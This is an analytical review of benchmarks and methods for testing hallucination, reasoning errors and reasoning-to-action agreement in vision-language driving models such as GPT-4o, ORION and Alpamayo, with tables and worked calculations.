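Xie and colleagues built DriveBench, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, to test for guessing. It has 20,498 questions on 19,200 frames and covers perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behavior. Twelve models answered the questions with clean images, with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, water on the lens and lost frames, and with black images. The team rebalanced the DriveLM answers first. They also used GPT-4o's results to remove unreasonable questions, such as those about turns that a single frame barely shows. Removing these questions should, if anything, have made the images more useful.

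The table gives the percentage of correct answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about how another road user is moving and one about the car's own next movement.

| | Other road user, clean | Other road user, black | Own car, clean | Own car, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
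| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |
| Humans | 93.3 | – | 69.5 | – |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going Ahead" to every question about other road users, regardless of the image. Its score of exactly 50 percent suggests that "Going Ahead" was still the right answer to half of these questions after rebalancing. If so, GPT-4o with clean images scored only nine points higher than a model that always gives the same answer.

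The questions also contain clues to the answers, because they identify an object by its camera and pixel coordinates, for example (480, 520) in the front view. An object in the middle of the front view is probably a car driving in the same direction. Without an image, Qwen2-VL-7B's answers varied with the stated camera and position.

Other models clearly did use the images. With black images, Phi-3 and Qwen2-VL-72B lost about 37 points on questions about other road users and scored below the 33 percent expected from random guessing among three options. They may have declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image but counts as an error when measuring accuracy.

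Xie and colleagues report GPT-3.5's grades for both open-ended and multiple-choice answers. Their table only partly supports their description of the grades with black images as closely aligned with those for clean images. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the grade was higher with a black image in 18 and more than 10 points lower in 17. GPT-4o's planning grade fell only from 75.8 to 73.2, while Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction grade fell from 49.4 to 5.6. Planning questions may be easier to answer from general knowledge, since "slow down and watch for pedestrians" is reasonable advice on many streets.

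GPT-4o's perception grade was about the same on clean images (35.4), corrupted images (35.3) and black images (36.5), so it probably wasn't relying much on the image. Its steady grade under corruptions such as fog and snow is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even though the human grade fell from 47.7 on clean images to 38.3 on corrupted ones.

Many models can identify a corrupted image when asked. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly named 76.7 percent of the weather corruptions. When the question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 corruption types, by up to 14.3 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The models more often answered that they could not determine how the object was moving. That answer lowers the score, but for a car it would be safer than a confident guess.

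### Adding correct descriptions to the prompt

*DriveAction* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the value of vision and language differently. This benchmark from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has 16,185 questions on 2,610 real driving scenarios, and it treats the driver's action as the correct one. Twelve general models averaged 90.7 percent when choosing an action with full information. Their average fell by 3.3 percentage points without "vision", 4.1 without "language" and 8.0 without either.

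In DriveAction, "vision" and "language" refer to correct questions and answers that the testers add to the prompt as text. The vision text describes what is on the road, such as a barrier ahead, and the language text explains what this means for the car. Three camera frames, the navigation instruction and the vehicle speeds appear to stay in the prompt throughout. So the 3.3-point loss measures how much a correct written description helps models that already have the images, and none of these losses measures the effect of switching off the cameras.

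In one case, construction blocked the road ahead. With only the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 chose to continue straight because "the road ahead is clear." After the testers added text about the obstacles, it correctly chose the right lane. Hao and colleagues picked this case because the model had failed without the text, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. When GPT-4.1 failed without the added text, they found that it tended to stay in its lane on navigation and efficiency questions and to stop at traffic lights, which are plausible defaults for a model that has missed something in the image.

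### Erasing the object a model names

Manalu and colleagues made a much smaller change to the image, erasing one object and leaving the rest of the scene as it was. They tested AutoVLA, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on real driving events from PhysicalAI-AV. From each trace, they took the object the model gave as its reason for acting, such as a stopped truck. A detector located the object, a segmentation model outlined it, and a video model followed the outline through the remaining frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand.

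An image-editing model called ObjectClear then filled the outlined area with plausible background. It also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could reveal the object. Five people rated samples from three editing tools, and ObjectClear averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for the next best. The team discarded a scene if the object was still recognizable, for example from the red glow of a car's taillights on the road. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

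Each model then generated a new trace and path from the edited images. The team read the traces and found that they no longer described the erased object as present or relevant. The car's motion history was unchanged, so a model that inferred objects from the car's braking might still have mentioned an erased truck.

Manalu and colleagues give no counts for this result. If it means zero cases out of 157 for Alpamayo 1.5, the true rate could still be as high as almost 2 percent, at 95 percent confidence and assuming independent scenes. For AutoVLA, which had fewer objects, it could be as high as almost 3 percent.

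This seems to contradict DriveBench, but the two tests differ in several ways. DriveBench's models were mostly general ones from 2024 or earlier, while Manalu and colleagues tested newer models trained to plan paths and explain them. DriveBench's questions also refer to an object "at (480, 520)", which presupposes that there is one, and the model has to choose an answer. A model writing a free trace can mention something else. A black image also removes all the evidence, while the erasure test leaves a normal street for the model to describe.

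Manalu and colleagues' choice of objects matters most for judging hallucinations, because they could erase only objects that they had found in the image. This excluded scenes where a trace cited something that wasn't there, such as a nonexistent truck. The 425 cases therefore contain only objects that the models had seen correctly, so a model could pass every one and still invent a truck on an empty road.

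The erasure test cannot detect objects that a model invents from nothing, such as ORION's phantom car, because an object that isn't in the image can't be erased. ORION was not in the test anyway, because most DriveLM scenes lacked a single removable object that the model would name as its reason. The inspection looked only for the erased object, so it did not establish whether vehicles newly cited after the edit were real. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first cited a stopped truck on the left and then, after the edit, a vehicle entering from the right. Finding invented objects still requires scenes with known contents, like the CARLA streets in VLADriveBench.

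### HCOENet: checking each object in the text

Fan and colleagues developed HCOENet, a five-step method for correcting a description after a model has written it. In one of their examples, a model described an intersection with a traffic light and a person beside a motorcycle, none of which existed, and advised waiting for the light to turn green. It also missed a traffic cone in the left lane.

1. A program splits the text into sentences, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B lists the objects in each one.
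2. Two vision-language models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, answer a question about each object, such as "Is there a traffic light in the image?" If they disagree, a version of InstructBLIP with a different language model decides.
3. Llama rewrites the sentences without the rejected objects.
4. The tagging model RAM++ lists the traffic objects it recognizes in the image. The detector Grounding DINO then tries to locate each one, and HCOENet keeps those with a detection score of at least 0.35.
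5. If a detected object is not among those confirmed in step 2, BLIP-2 writes a sentence about it, and HCOENet adds the sentence to the description.

In the last two steps, the system writes about an object only after a detector has found it in the image. These steps could add the traffic cone to the description, or a real object that the checkers had wrongly rejected.

The table shows how the steps affected LLaVA-1.5-7B on CODA. The model answered POPE questions with the description in its prompt, and the questions about absent objects used the most frequent objects in the dataset. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly said were present is 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall), the same calculation as for unconnected lanes.

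| Description | Real objects missed | Absent objects accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.9% | 56.6% | 69.9 |
| Checked (steps 1–3) | 19.5% | 44.6% | 71.5 |
| With objects from tagger and detector | 9.9% | 60.9% | 71.8 |
| With objects from tagger alone | 5.7% | 85.0% | 67.6 |
| Full HCOENet | 11.7% | 52.3% | 73.4 |

Checking removed some invented objects but also some real ones, and recovery added missed objects along with new false ones. The full system had the best F1 score, but the model still accepted more than half of the absent objects as present. The detector is essential, because with the tagger alone the model accepted 85 percent of absent objects.

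F1 can also rise while a model invents more objects. Fan and colleagues' largest headline F1 gain, 12.6 points, was for the small model Mini-InternVL-4B, tested with randomly chosen absent objects. The share of real objects it missed fell from 45.1 to 22.3 percent, but the share of absent objects it accepted rose from 4.5 to 13.1 percent. That may be a good trade where missed pedestrians are the main danger, but it does not show that the model hallucinated less.

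Adding two more checkers to BLIP-2 raised the F1 score only from 73.2 to 73.4. The two main checkers use the same language model, FlanT5-XXL, so they are likely to share some errors. For example, if each of the three checkers wrongly accepts an absent traffic light 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the group accepts it in 10.4 percent of cases. If the two main checkers always make the same mistake, the figure is 20 percent, because the third checker is never consulted.

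HCOENet checks only whether objects exist, so it would miss a wrong traffic light color or a parked car described as overtaking. Fan and colleagues leave such errors to future work. HCOENet also doesn't check the sentences that BLIP-2 adds at the end. It takes about 22 seconds per image, which is too slow to use while driving, so it is better suited to preparing training data. Fan and colleagues used it to describe about 50,000 images, without checking the descriptions manually.

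Even a much faster version would not automatically correct the driving, because a model such as AutoVLA would have to plan again from the corrected text.

Detectors also need a usable image. Xie and colleagues used the vision-language model InternVL2 to identify the type of corruption and select a matching image-restoration model. On corrupted images, this raised the combined detection score of the object detector BEVFormer from 30.6 to 35.4. Its score on clean images was 51.7. They did not test whether restored images improve a model's text, which they left to future work.

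Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) tries to reduce the influence of the language prior while the model is choosing its words. It compares the model's word probabilities for the original image with those for a distorted copy. If "red" is just as likely with the distorted image, the word probably depends little on the image, and VCD lowers its score relative to words that do. In Fan and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD raised the F1 score from 69.9 to 70.1 when the absent objects were frequent ones, but lowered it from 83.6 to 79.8 when they were chosen at random.

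### Ranking captions by how well they agree

*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* describes a faster approach. Several models caption the same image, or one model captions it several times, and a program selects the caption that best fits the others. The program doesn't use the image or a reference answer.

A sentence encoder first turns each caption into a vector of *d* numbers, and the program stacks the *n* vectors as the rows of a matrix *M*. It then splits the matrix into *M* = *R* + *E*. *R* contains the main patterns that the captions share, and *E* contains what is left over. The program finds *R* with a singular value decomposition, which breaks *M* into components of decreasing strength σ₁, σ₂ and so on. It keeps the smallest number of components *r* for which

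(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.95.

A caption's hallucination score is the length of its row in *E*,

*h*ᵢ = ‖*E*ᵢ‖ = √(Σₖ *E*ᵢₖ²),

and the program selects the caption with the lowest score.

For a small example, take four captions and invented embeddings of only two numbers each. The street has parked cars but no bus.

| Caption | Embedding | Part in *R* | Part in *E* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
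| "Cars are parked on the right." | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| "Parked cars line the right side." | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| "There is a row of parked cars on the right." | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| "Cars are parked on the right and a bus is ahead." | (1, −0.3) | (1, 0) | (0, −0.3) | 0.3 |

Here σ₁² = 4 and σ₂² = 0.12, so the first component accounts for 97 percent of the total and the program keeps only that one. The caption with the invented bus has the highest score and comes last.

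The experiment used 300 nuScenes frames and small versions of DeepSeek-VL2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. To provoke hallucinations, the researchers shrank the images to about 400 by 300 pixels and made the output more random. GPT-4o labeled each sentence using the nuScenes annotations, and people checked the labels.

| Method | Captions free of hallucination | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no selection | 71–80% | – |
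| Low-rank selection, captions from one model | 73–81% | – |
| Three models debating their captions | 79–82% | 1.72–2.56 s |
| Low-rank selection, captions from three models | 87% | 0.84 s |

The paper claims a 19 percent improvement over unfiltered captions. In its results table, the gain is 7 percentage points over LLaVA alone and 16 points over either of the other two models. The method runs three models at once, and a car moving at 10 meters per second travels more than 8 meters before the selected caption is ready.

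The score depends on wording as well as content. Two of the paper's example captions differ only in that one says "a street" and the other "a street scene", yet they score 0.0581 and 0.0857. Because the embeddings are this sensitive to wording, unusual phrasing can make a true caption score worse.

Errors that the models share are a more serious problem. Suppose the first three captions in the example all mention a nonexistent bus and only the fourth leaves it out. With the same embeddings, the calculation gives the same scores, so the true caption comes last and the program selects one with the bus. The paper acknowledges that neither its method nor debate can correct an object that all the models invent. Captions from a single model are especially likely to share errors. Ten captions from ORION, for example, might well all include its phantom car. This may explain why selecting among captions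 from one model gained only 1 to 7 points.

Agreement can also hide a real hazard. If three models miss a pedestrian between parked cars and the fourth mentions her, the fourth model's caption gets the worst score because it differs from the others. The 87 percent figure would not reveal this failure because it counts invented content, not omissions.

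## Checking the reasoning for contradictions and false inferences

To find logical errors in a driving model's text, a reviewer has to check whether each conclusion follows from the stated facts. Removing invented objects from the text does not correct these errors.

### Five kinds of logical slip

| Kind of slip | Example trace | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within a trace | "The left lane is empty. Wait for the van in the left lane to pass." | Both sentences cannot be true. |
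| Wrong causal link | "A pedestrian is crossing ahead and a car is parked on the shoulder. Stop because of the parked car." | The pedestrian is the reason to stop. |
| Misapplied traffic rule | "There is a stop sign and no cross traffic. Continue without stopping." | A stop sign requires a stop even on an empty road. |
| Wrong prediction of another road user | "The cyclist ahead is signaling left. She will keep right, so overtake her on the left." | Her signal means that she is about to move left. |
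| Reversal between consecutive frames | "Turn left at the junction," then a tenth of a second later, "Turn right at the junction." | Neither the road nor the route instruction has changed. |

The reviewer should judge a prediction only by what the model's images showed when it wrote the trace. If a cyclist rides straight ahead without signaling and then suddenly swerves, a prediction that she would continue straight was wrong but reasonable. A change of plan between frames can also be justified, for example when a light turns from red to green.

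### Separating slips from perception errors

Suppose the light is green and the trace reads "The light is red; stop." The model got the color wrong, but stopping follows from what it wrote, so the trace contains a perception error and no logical slip. A reviewer can keep the two apart by marking each trace in three passes:

1. Label every statement as an observation, a prediction, an inference or a decision.
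2. Compare the observations with the image, and mark invented objects, wrong details and important omissions.
3. Treat the trace's observations as true, even the false ones, and mark a slip wherever the rest does not follow from them.

If the trace at the green light reads "The light is red, so the way is clear; go," it gets the color wrong and then draws a false inference from it, but the two errors cancel out and the decision is right. A trace that omits something, such as "Clear road; keep speed," may contain no contradiction or false inference.

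In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), raters give each reasoning trace separate scores from 0 to 2 for grounding in the scene, absence of hallucination, specificity and causal coherence. A trace that cites a nonexistent red light as the reason to stop would lose points for hallucination but could still get full marks for coherence.

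### Drive-P2D and its error categories

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts reasoning errors into nine categories. Its benchmark, first released in January 2026 as AutoDriDM, has 6,650 questions on 1,295 front-camera images. Two experienced drivers labeled each question, and a third person settled disagreements. The six tasks progress from objects to the whole scene to decisions.

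| Task | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Most important object | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| State of a given object | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| Weather and light | 92.5 | 77.2 |
| Special factors, such as roadworks | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Best action | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| Risk of a given action | 51.9 | 38.2 |

For two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the team calculated the correlations between scores on different tasks. Most coefficients were between −0.2 and 0.2, so a model that understood the objects was hardly more likely to choose the right action. The correlations may be weak partly because of the questions, since the weather often doesn't affect the best action. Scoring answers as either right or wrong also limits how high a correlation can be. But if the coefficients compare answers image by image, the limit for the 72B model's scores on object states and best actions is about 0.75, far above the reported values.

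The team also tested the models on pairs of nearly identical scenes. LLaVA-7B chose the right action for 44.6 percent of the single images, but never for both images in a pair. If its answers to the two images were independent, it would get both right in about 20 percent of pairs. The result is consistent with the model giving the same answer to both images even when a small difference between them changes the correct action.

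The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the team sorted the errors into these categories:

- logical reasoning error: the conclusion violates causality or traffic rules;
- semantic feature omission: the model overlooks or misjudges a cue, such as a turn signal;
- hallucination;
- modality imbalance: it relies too heavily on either the text or the image;
- spatial misjudgment;
- limited inference: it decides from too little of the scene;
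- generalization deficit: it fails in rare situations;
- decision boundary instability: a small change in the input flips the action;
- target priority misjudgment: it ranks competing goals wrongly.

Logical reasoning errors were the most frequent type in both Qwen models, with feature omissions and hallucinations also in the top three. Some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. Logical errors are defined as cases where perception "may be correct", so they can include traces in which the model also misread the scene. The ranking therefore doesn't establish that the models are worse at reasoning than at perception. Decision boundary instability is hard to identify from a single trace because revealing it requires a second, slightly different input.

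To label errors automatically, Tang, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 manually labeled outputs. Its labels exactly matched the human labels for 65.4 percent of 180 other outputs, compared with 48.1 percent for GPT-4.1. On a larger set of 480, it matched 64.8 percent. The model can help find examples for review, but its labels differ from the human ones for about one output in three, so small differences in its error counts are not reliable evidence that one driving model makes fewer errors than another. It also takes the correct answer as input, so it cannot check reasoning traces during driving.

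### Contradictions in long and short traces

ORION answers three questions in turn, about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. Nguyen and colleagues manually inspected 126 of these three-part traces and found genuine contradictions between the answers in 14.3% (95% confidence interval 9.2–21.5%). Alpamayo's rate was below 0.2%.

The difference in length matters even more for contradictions than for hallucinations, because a text with *n* claims has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of claims. With the claim counts assumed earlier, ORION's eight claims make 28 pairs and Alpamayo's two make only one. Suppose that each pair conflicts independently with probability *q*. ORION's rate then gives

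1 − (1 − *q*)²⁸ = 0.143, so *q* ≈ 0.0055.

A two-claim trace would contradict itself about 0.55 percent of the time. On these assumptions, length explains most of the gap, but Alpamayo still does better than expected from its short traces alone. Asking Alpamayo the same three questions as ORION would give a more direct comparison.

Checking one trace at a time would miss Alpamayo's switches between left and right turns. A tester could compare the maneuvers in successive traces and flag every reversal not explained by a change in the scene or route.

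### Shuffled answers and predicted scenes

Models can also change their answers when only the wording of a question or the order of its options changes. In *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each multiple-choice question four times, with the four options in a different order each time. A model got credit only if it was right all four times. The questions came from FutureVQA, their set of about 2,700 human-written questions and answers. In this test, the models saw the image each question was about.

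Some of the drop from one trial to four occurs because lucky guesses rarely repeat. If a model always answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses the rest at random, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on one trial and *k* + (1 − *k*)/256 on four. The last column shows the result of applying this calculation to the single-trial scores.

| Model | One trial | Four trials | Four trials, predicted from guessing |
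|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.0% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| CogVLM-17B | 53.1% | 29.3% | 37.7% |

Guessing accounts for most of the drop in all four models. The remaining drop, largest for CogVLM, suggests that option order also influenced the answers.

In the main test, the models watched five seconds of video and answered questions about what the scene would be like 1 to 12 seconds later. GPT-4o's four-trial accuracy fell from 59.1 percent at one second to 31.6 percent at twelve. LLaVA-Video's fell less, from 53.7 to 43.4 percent, so GPT-4o was better at reading images but worse at long predictions. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because nobody can predict that a car will come out of a side street twelve seconds later. But Chang and colleagues also describe models that interpret a vehicle's intention correctly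 and then predict a scene that conflicts with it, or get the timing of events wrong.

In the team's remedy, a model first describes the actual future frames. A copy of the model then learns to produce those descriptions from the earlier frames alone, working forward one second at a time. For one base model, this raised accuracy twelve seconds ahead from 38.1 to 43.6 percent but hardly changed it one second ahead (60.2 to 60.8 percent). The copy can learn the original model's mistakes, and the step-by-step predictions take longer to generate.

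### Identifying which objects matter

To avoid wrong causal links, a model has to identify which visible objects affect the car. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides objects in nuScenes scenes into three groups. An object is active if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. A distractor, such as a car parked well out of the way, is visible but has no plausible effect.

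The benchmark has 7,285 questions about what affects the car, what would happen if something changed, and what would have happened if the past had been different. Random guessing would score 45.8 percent. The last column shows the average score, from 0 to 2, that two language models gave the written reasoning.

| Model | All questions | Active | Dormant | Distractor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
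| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 1.19 |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% | 71.7% | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 73.5% | 1.35 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.6% | 60.8% | 1.18 |
| ORION | 57.3% | 30.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% | 0.19 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 30.7% | 32.7% | 0.71 |

ORION did well on distractors and badly on active objects, as expected of a model that tends to deny that anything affects the car. Its reasoning score was the lowest of the 13 models tested. Alpamayo 1.5 was one of four models that scored below chance. The scoring program looks for an answer such as "Yes" or "B" and counts unreadable answers as wrong, so a model trained to write driving traces may lose points for the format of its answers as well as for its reasoning.

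Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model with the same language backbone. OpenREAD scored only 2.3 points lower than its counterpart, Qwen3-VL-8B. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training rewards, arguing that models lose more points when the reward ties their reasoning to recorded paths than when it grades answers separately. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward because it includes only four such pairs of models, which also differ in training data and output format.

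The team found almost no correlation between question accuracy and trajectory error (*r* = −0.1). But with 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction.

To produce the labels, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a graph of causes for each scene, and human reviewers changed 46 percent of the graphs, mostly because the model had put objects in the wrong group. A later audit of 365 finished questions found errors in 0.8 percent. The labels still depend on human judgment because nobody can observe what the driver would have done without a given object.

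### What counterfactual training changes

Some developers try to improve causal reasoning by training models on counterfactuals, such as "If the truck had not braked, there would have been no accident." In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) fine-tuned five models on accident videos, with and without counterfactual reasoning. Each model had to detect whether there was an accident, describe the scene and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed.

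The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with counterfactual training. The last column averages accuracy on clips with and without an accident, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 50.

| Model | Correct "stop" | Correct "keep speed" | Accident recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 78.0 → 67.2 | 56.0 → 55.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 83.2 → 78.8 | 56.5 → 60.2 |
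| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 74.3 → 73.8 | 59.5 → 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 | 55.2 → 54.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 | 50.6 → 50.5 |

After counterfactual training, all five models got better at stopping correctly and worse at continuing correctly. Except for InternVL2-2B, they hardly improved at telling accidents from ordinary driving. The training mainly made them more cautious. This effect persisted after reinforcement learning, when Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "stop" correctly in 41.9 percent of cases with counterfactual training and 17.9 percent without it.

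Oh and Lee also masked objects in the videos. People selectively changed their decisions when the masked object had caused the accident. The models changed theirs about as often when the object was irrelevant, which suggests they had not learned to identify the cause. These were small models choosing among three actions, so larger ones might learn more from the same training. Extra caution may also be worthwhile if the accidents it prevents outweigh the needless stops.

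### Annotators who know what happened next

Faulty reasoning can also come from the training texts. An annotator who knows that the car turned right can look for a reason to turn right, and may invent one. NVIDIA's two-second rule for the Alpamayo labels excludes later events, but it doesn't stop an annotator who knows the decision from choosing a convenient earlier cause.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect on 100 scenes in which the recorded driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. For each scene, the vision-language model Qwen3.5-397B wrote two traces from prompts that were identical except that one included the car's recorded path over the next five seconds. Two people scored all 200 traces without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

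Raters reported a severe hallucination in 29.0 percent of their ratings when the path was hidden from the model, compared with 50.0 percent when the model was given the path. In one trace written with the path, the model described a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. When raters compared the two traces for each scene, they preferred the one written without the path in 60.5 percent of judgments and the other in 24.0 percent, with the rest tied.

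Hiding the path clearly helped, but many severe hallucinations remained. The team chose difficult scenes and used only one model to write the traces, so the rates may be lower in ordinary traffic. The raters didn't see the recorded path either, so a well-argued trace could score highly even if it recommended the wrong maneuver.

The proposed remedy uses the recorded path to check the decision after the model has made it:

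1. The model sees the camera images, the car's motion and the route instruction. It writes its reasoning and commits to a decision, such as slowing to a stop.
2. It then sees six possible paths and picks the one closest to its decision. One of the six is a close match for the recorded path.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the result with *R* = *R*ₚₐₜₕ × *R*ᵣₑₐₛₒₙ. The first factor is 1 for the path that matches the recording and 0 for any other. The second is the weighted share of scene-specific criteria that the reasoning meets.

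A reasoning trace that meets criteria worth five of six points scores 0.83 if the model picks the right path and 0 if it picks a wrong one.

Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right path in 28.1 percent of cases when it saw the options from the start, and in 56.6 percent when it had to decide first. The full training raised its accuracy to 77.9 percent. Rewarding only the choice of path raised accuracy almost as much, to 76.4 percent, but the reasoning score was much lower (0.442 against 0.658, where 1 is best).

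The method still depends on other models to judge the reasoning. One vision-language model writes the criteria from the images, and a judge model that doesn't see the images checks the trace against those criteria. If the criteria include a sign that doesn't exist, training will reward the driving model for mentioning it. The highest reasoning score, 0.934, went to a version trained to imitate text written by Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen3.5-397B also assigned the scores, so it may have favored its own style, although Huang and colleagues report strong agreement between its scores and human ratings.

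## Comparing the stated maneuver with the planned path

To count reasoning-to-action errors, a tester has to describe the model's stated maneuver and its planned positions in the same terms. This is hard because a sentence like "Stop for the pedestrian" contains no speeds, and a single verb can stand for a series of movements. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a lane change to the left may consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten the car, and then going straight, often with gentle acceleration.

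Testers usually report action alignment, the share of cases in which the stated maneuver matches the planned one. A mismatch is a reasoning-to-action error only if the text is correct. For example, if the car is at a red light, the trace reads "The light is green; keep speed" and the car brakes, the text and path disagree, but the path is correct.

### Turning words and speeds into the same classes

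In VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues compare only speed. They label the text and the path each with one or two of three classes (accelerate, maintain and decelerate) and count agreement if the two share a class. They allow more than one class because driving language is ambiguous. "Maintain speed" means holding speed on an open road, but for a car that has almost stopped it usually means getting back up to speed.

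Language-model judges identify the intention in the text, and the car's current speed determines the classes:

| Text | Current speed | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| "Maintain speed" or "speed up" | 5 m/s or more | maintain, accelerate |
| "Maintain speed" or "speed up" | below 5 m/s | accelerate |
| "Slow down" or "stop" | above 1 m/s | decelerate |
| "Slow down" or "stop" | 1 m/s or less | decelerate, maintain |

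The program treats "keep distance" as "maintain speed" if a collision with the car in front is more than two seconds away at the current closing speed, and as "slow down" otherwise.

For the path, the program compares the current speed *v* with the target speed *v*\* that the car's controller derives from the planned waypoints:

δ = (*v*\* − *v*) / *v*.

A rise in speed of more than 10 percent counts as accelerate, and a fall of more than 10 percent counts as decelerate. A smaller fall counts as either maintain or decelerate, and a smaller rise or no change counts as either maintain or accelerate. At speeds of 1 m/s or less, the program applies a threshold of 0.1 m/s to the change in speed instead of 10 percent. A target speed below 0.05 m/s always counts as decelerate.

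| Current speed | Text | Classes from text | Target speed | Classes from path | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | "Slow down" | decelerate | 5.7 m/s | maintain, decelerate | yes |
| 6 m/s | "Slow down" | decelerate | 6.3 m/s | maintain, accelerate | no |
| 6 m/s | "Maintain speed" | maintain, accelerate | 5.7 m/s | maintain, decelerate | yes |
| 0.8 m/s | "Stop" | decelerate, maintain | 0.8 m/s | maintain, accelerate | yes |
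| 3 m/s | "Maintain speed" | accelerate | 2.9 m/s | maintain, decelerate | no |

The rules are deliberately lenient. At 6 m/s, a target speed of 5.7 m/s agrees with both "slow down" and "maintain speed," so agreement is weak evidence of which instruction the car followed. The rules can also be too strict. At 3 m/s, a car that tries to hold its current speed fails the "maintain speed" test if its target speed drops by even a few centimeters per second.

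A car waiting at a light produces ten comparisons per second without moving, so a simple average would mostly describe standing still. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide the route into one-meter segments and average over those:

alignment = (1/*B*) Σ_b (agreeing steps in segment *b* / all steps in segment *b*),

where *B* is the number of segments. Suppose a car travels 10 meters at 5 m/s with text and path in agreement, then waits ten seconds at a red light while its text reads "speed up." Ignoring the braking, 20 of 120 steps agree, or 17 percent. By segment, ten of eleven agree, or 91 percent. The second figure better describes the route, but it almost hides ten seconds of text urging the car through a red light.

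### Agreement near a hazard

The table gives alignment in percent by distance from the pedestrian, car, light or sign. Each cell lists the values for ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in that order, and a dash means there were too few observations.

| Scene | More than 20 m | 10 to 20 m | Less than 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in lane | 99 / 100 / 100 | 82 / 100 / 99 | 79 / 100 / 100 |
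| Pedestrian crossing | 100 / 91 / 94 | 94 / 59 / 56 | 92 / 40 / 47 |
| Stopped car in lane | 100 / 87 / 96 | 92 / 64 / 13 | 90 / – / – |
| Stopped car in next lane | 98 / 96 / 99 | 100 / 50 / 82 | 98 / 74 / 52 |
| Red light | 87 / 72 / 73 | 83 / 84 / 67 | 77 / 87 / 96 |
| Green light | 90 / 76 / 80 | 84 / 86 / 55 | 88 / 62 / 50 |
| Stop sign | 91 / 80 / 91 | 74 / 92 / 100 | 76 / 59 / 95 |

ORION stays between 74 and 100 percent. R1 falls to 40 percent when close to a crossing pedestrian, and Alpamayo 1.5 falls to 13 percent when at medium distance from a car blocking its lane.

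Nguyen and colleagues attribute the close-range decline to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early, so the car is already crawling well before it reaches the hazard, while the text still calls for slowing down. If the trace reads "stop" when the car's current and target speeds are both 2 m/s, the rules count a disagreement. If both speeds were 0.9 m/s, the same trace would count as agreement. The two dashes for the stopped car fit this account because they suggest that neither Alpamayo model spent much time within 10 meters of it. The 13 percent may largely reflect a car that had already done most of its braking.

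Timing doesn't explain all of the mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues found that at speeds between 2 and 4 m/s, R1's text called for slowing in 1,060 cases and accelerating in 1,357, but the target speed stayed within 10 percent of the current speed in every case. Early braking would not explain the missing acceleration. However, some of the traces counted as calling for acceleration may have read only "maintain speed," which the rules classify as accelerating when the car is traveling below 5 m/s.

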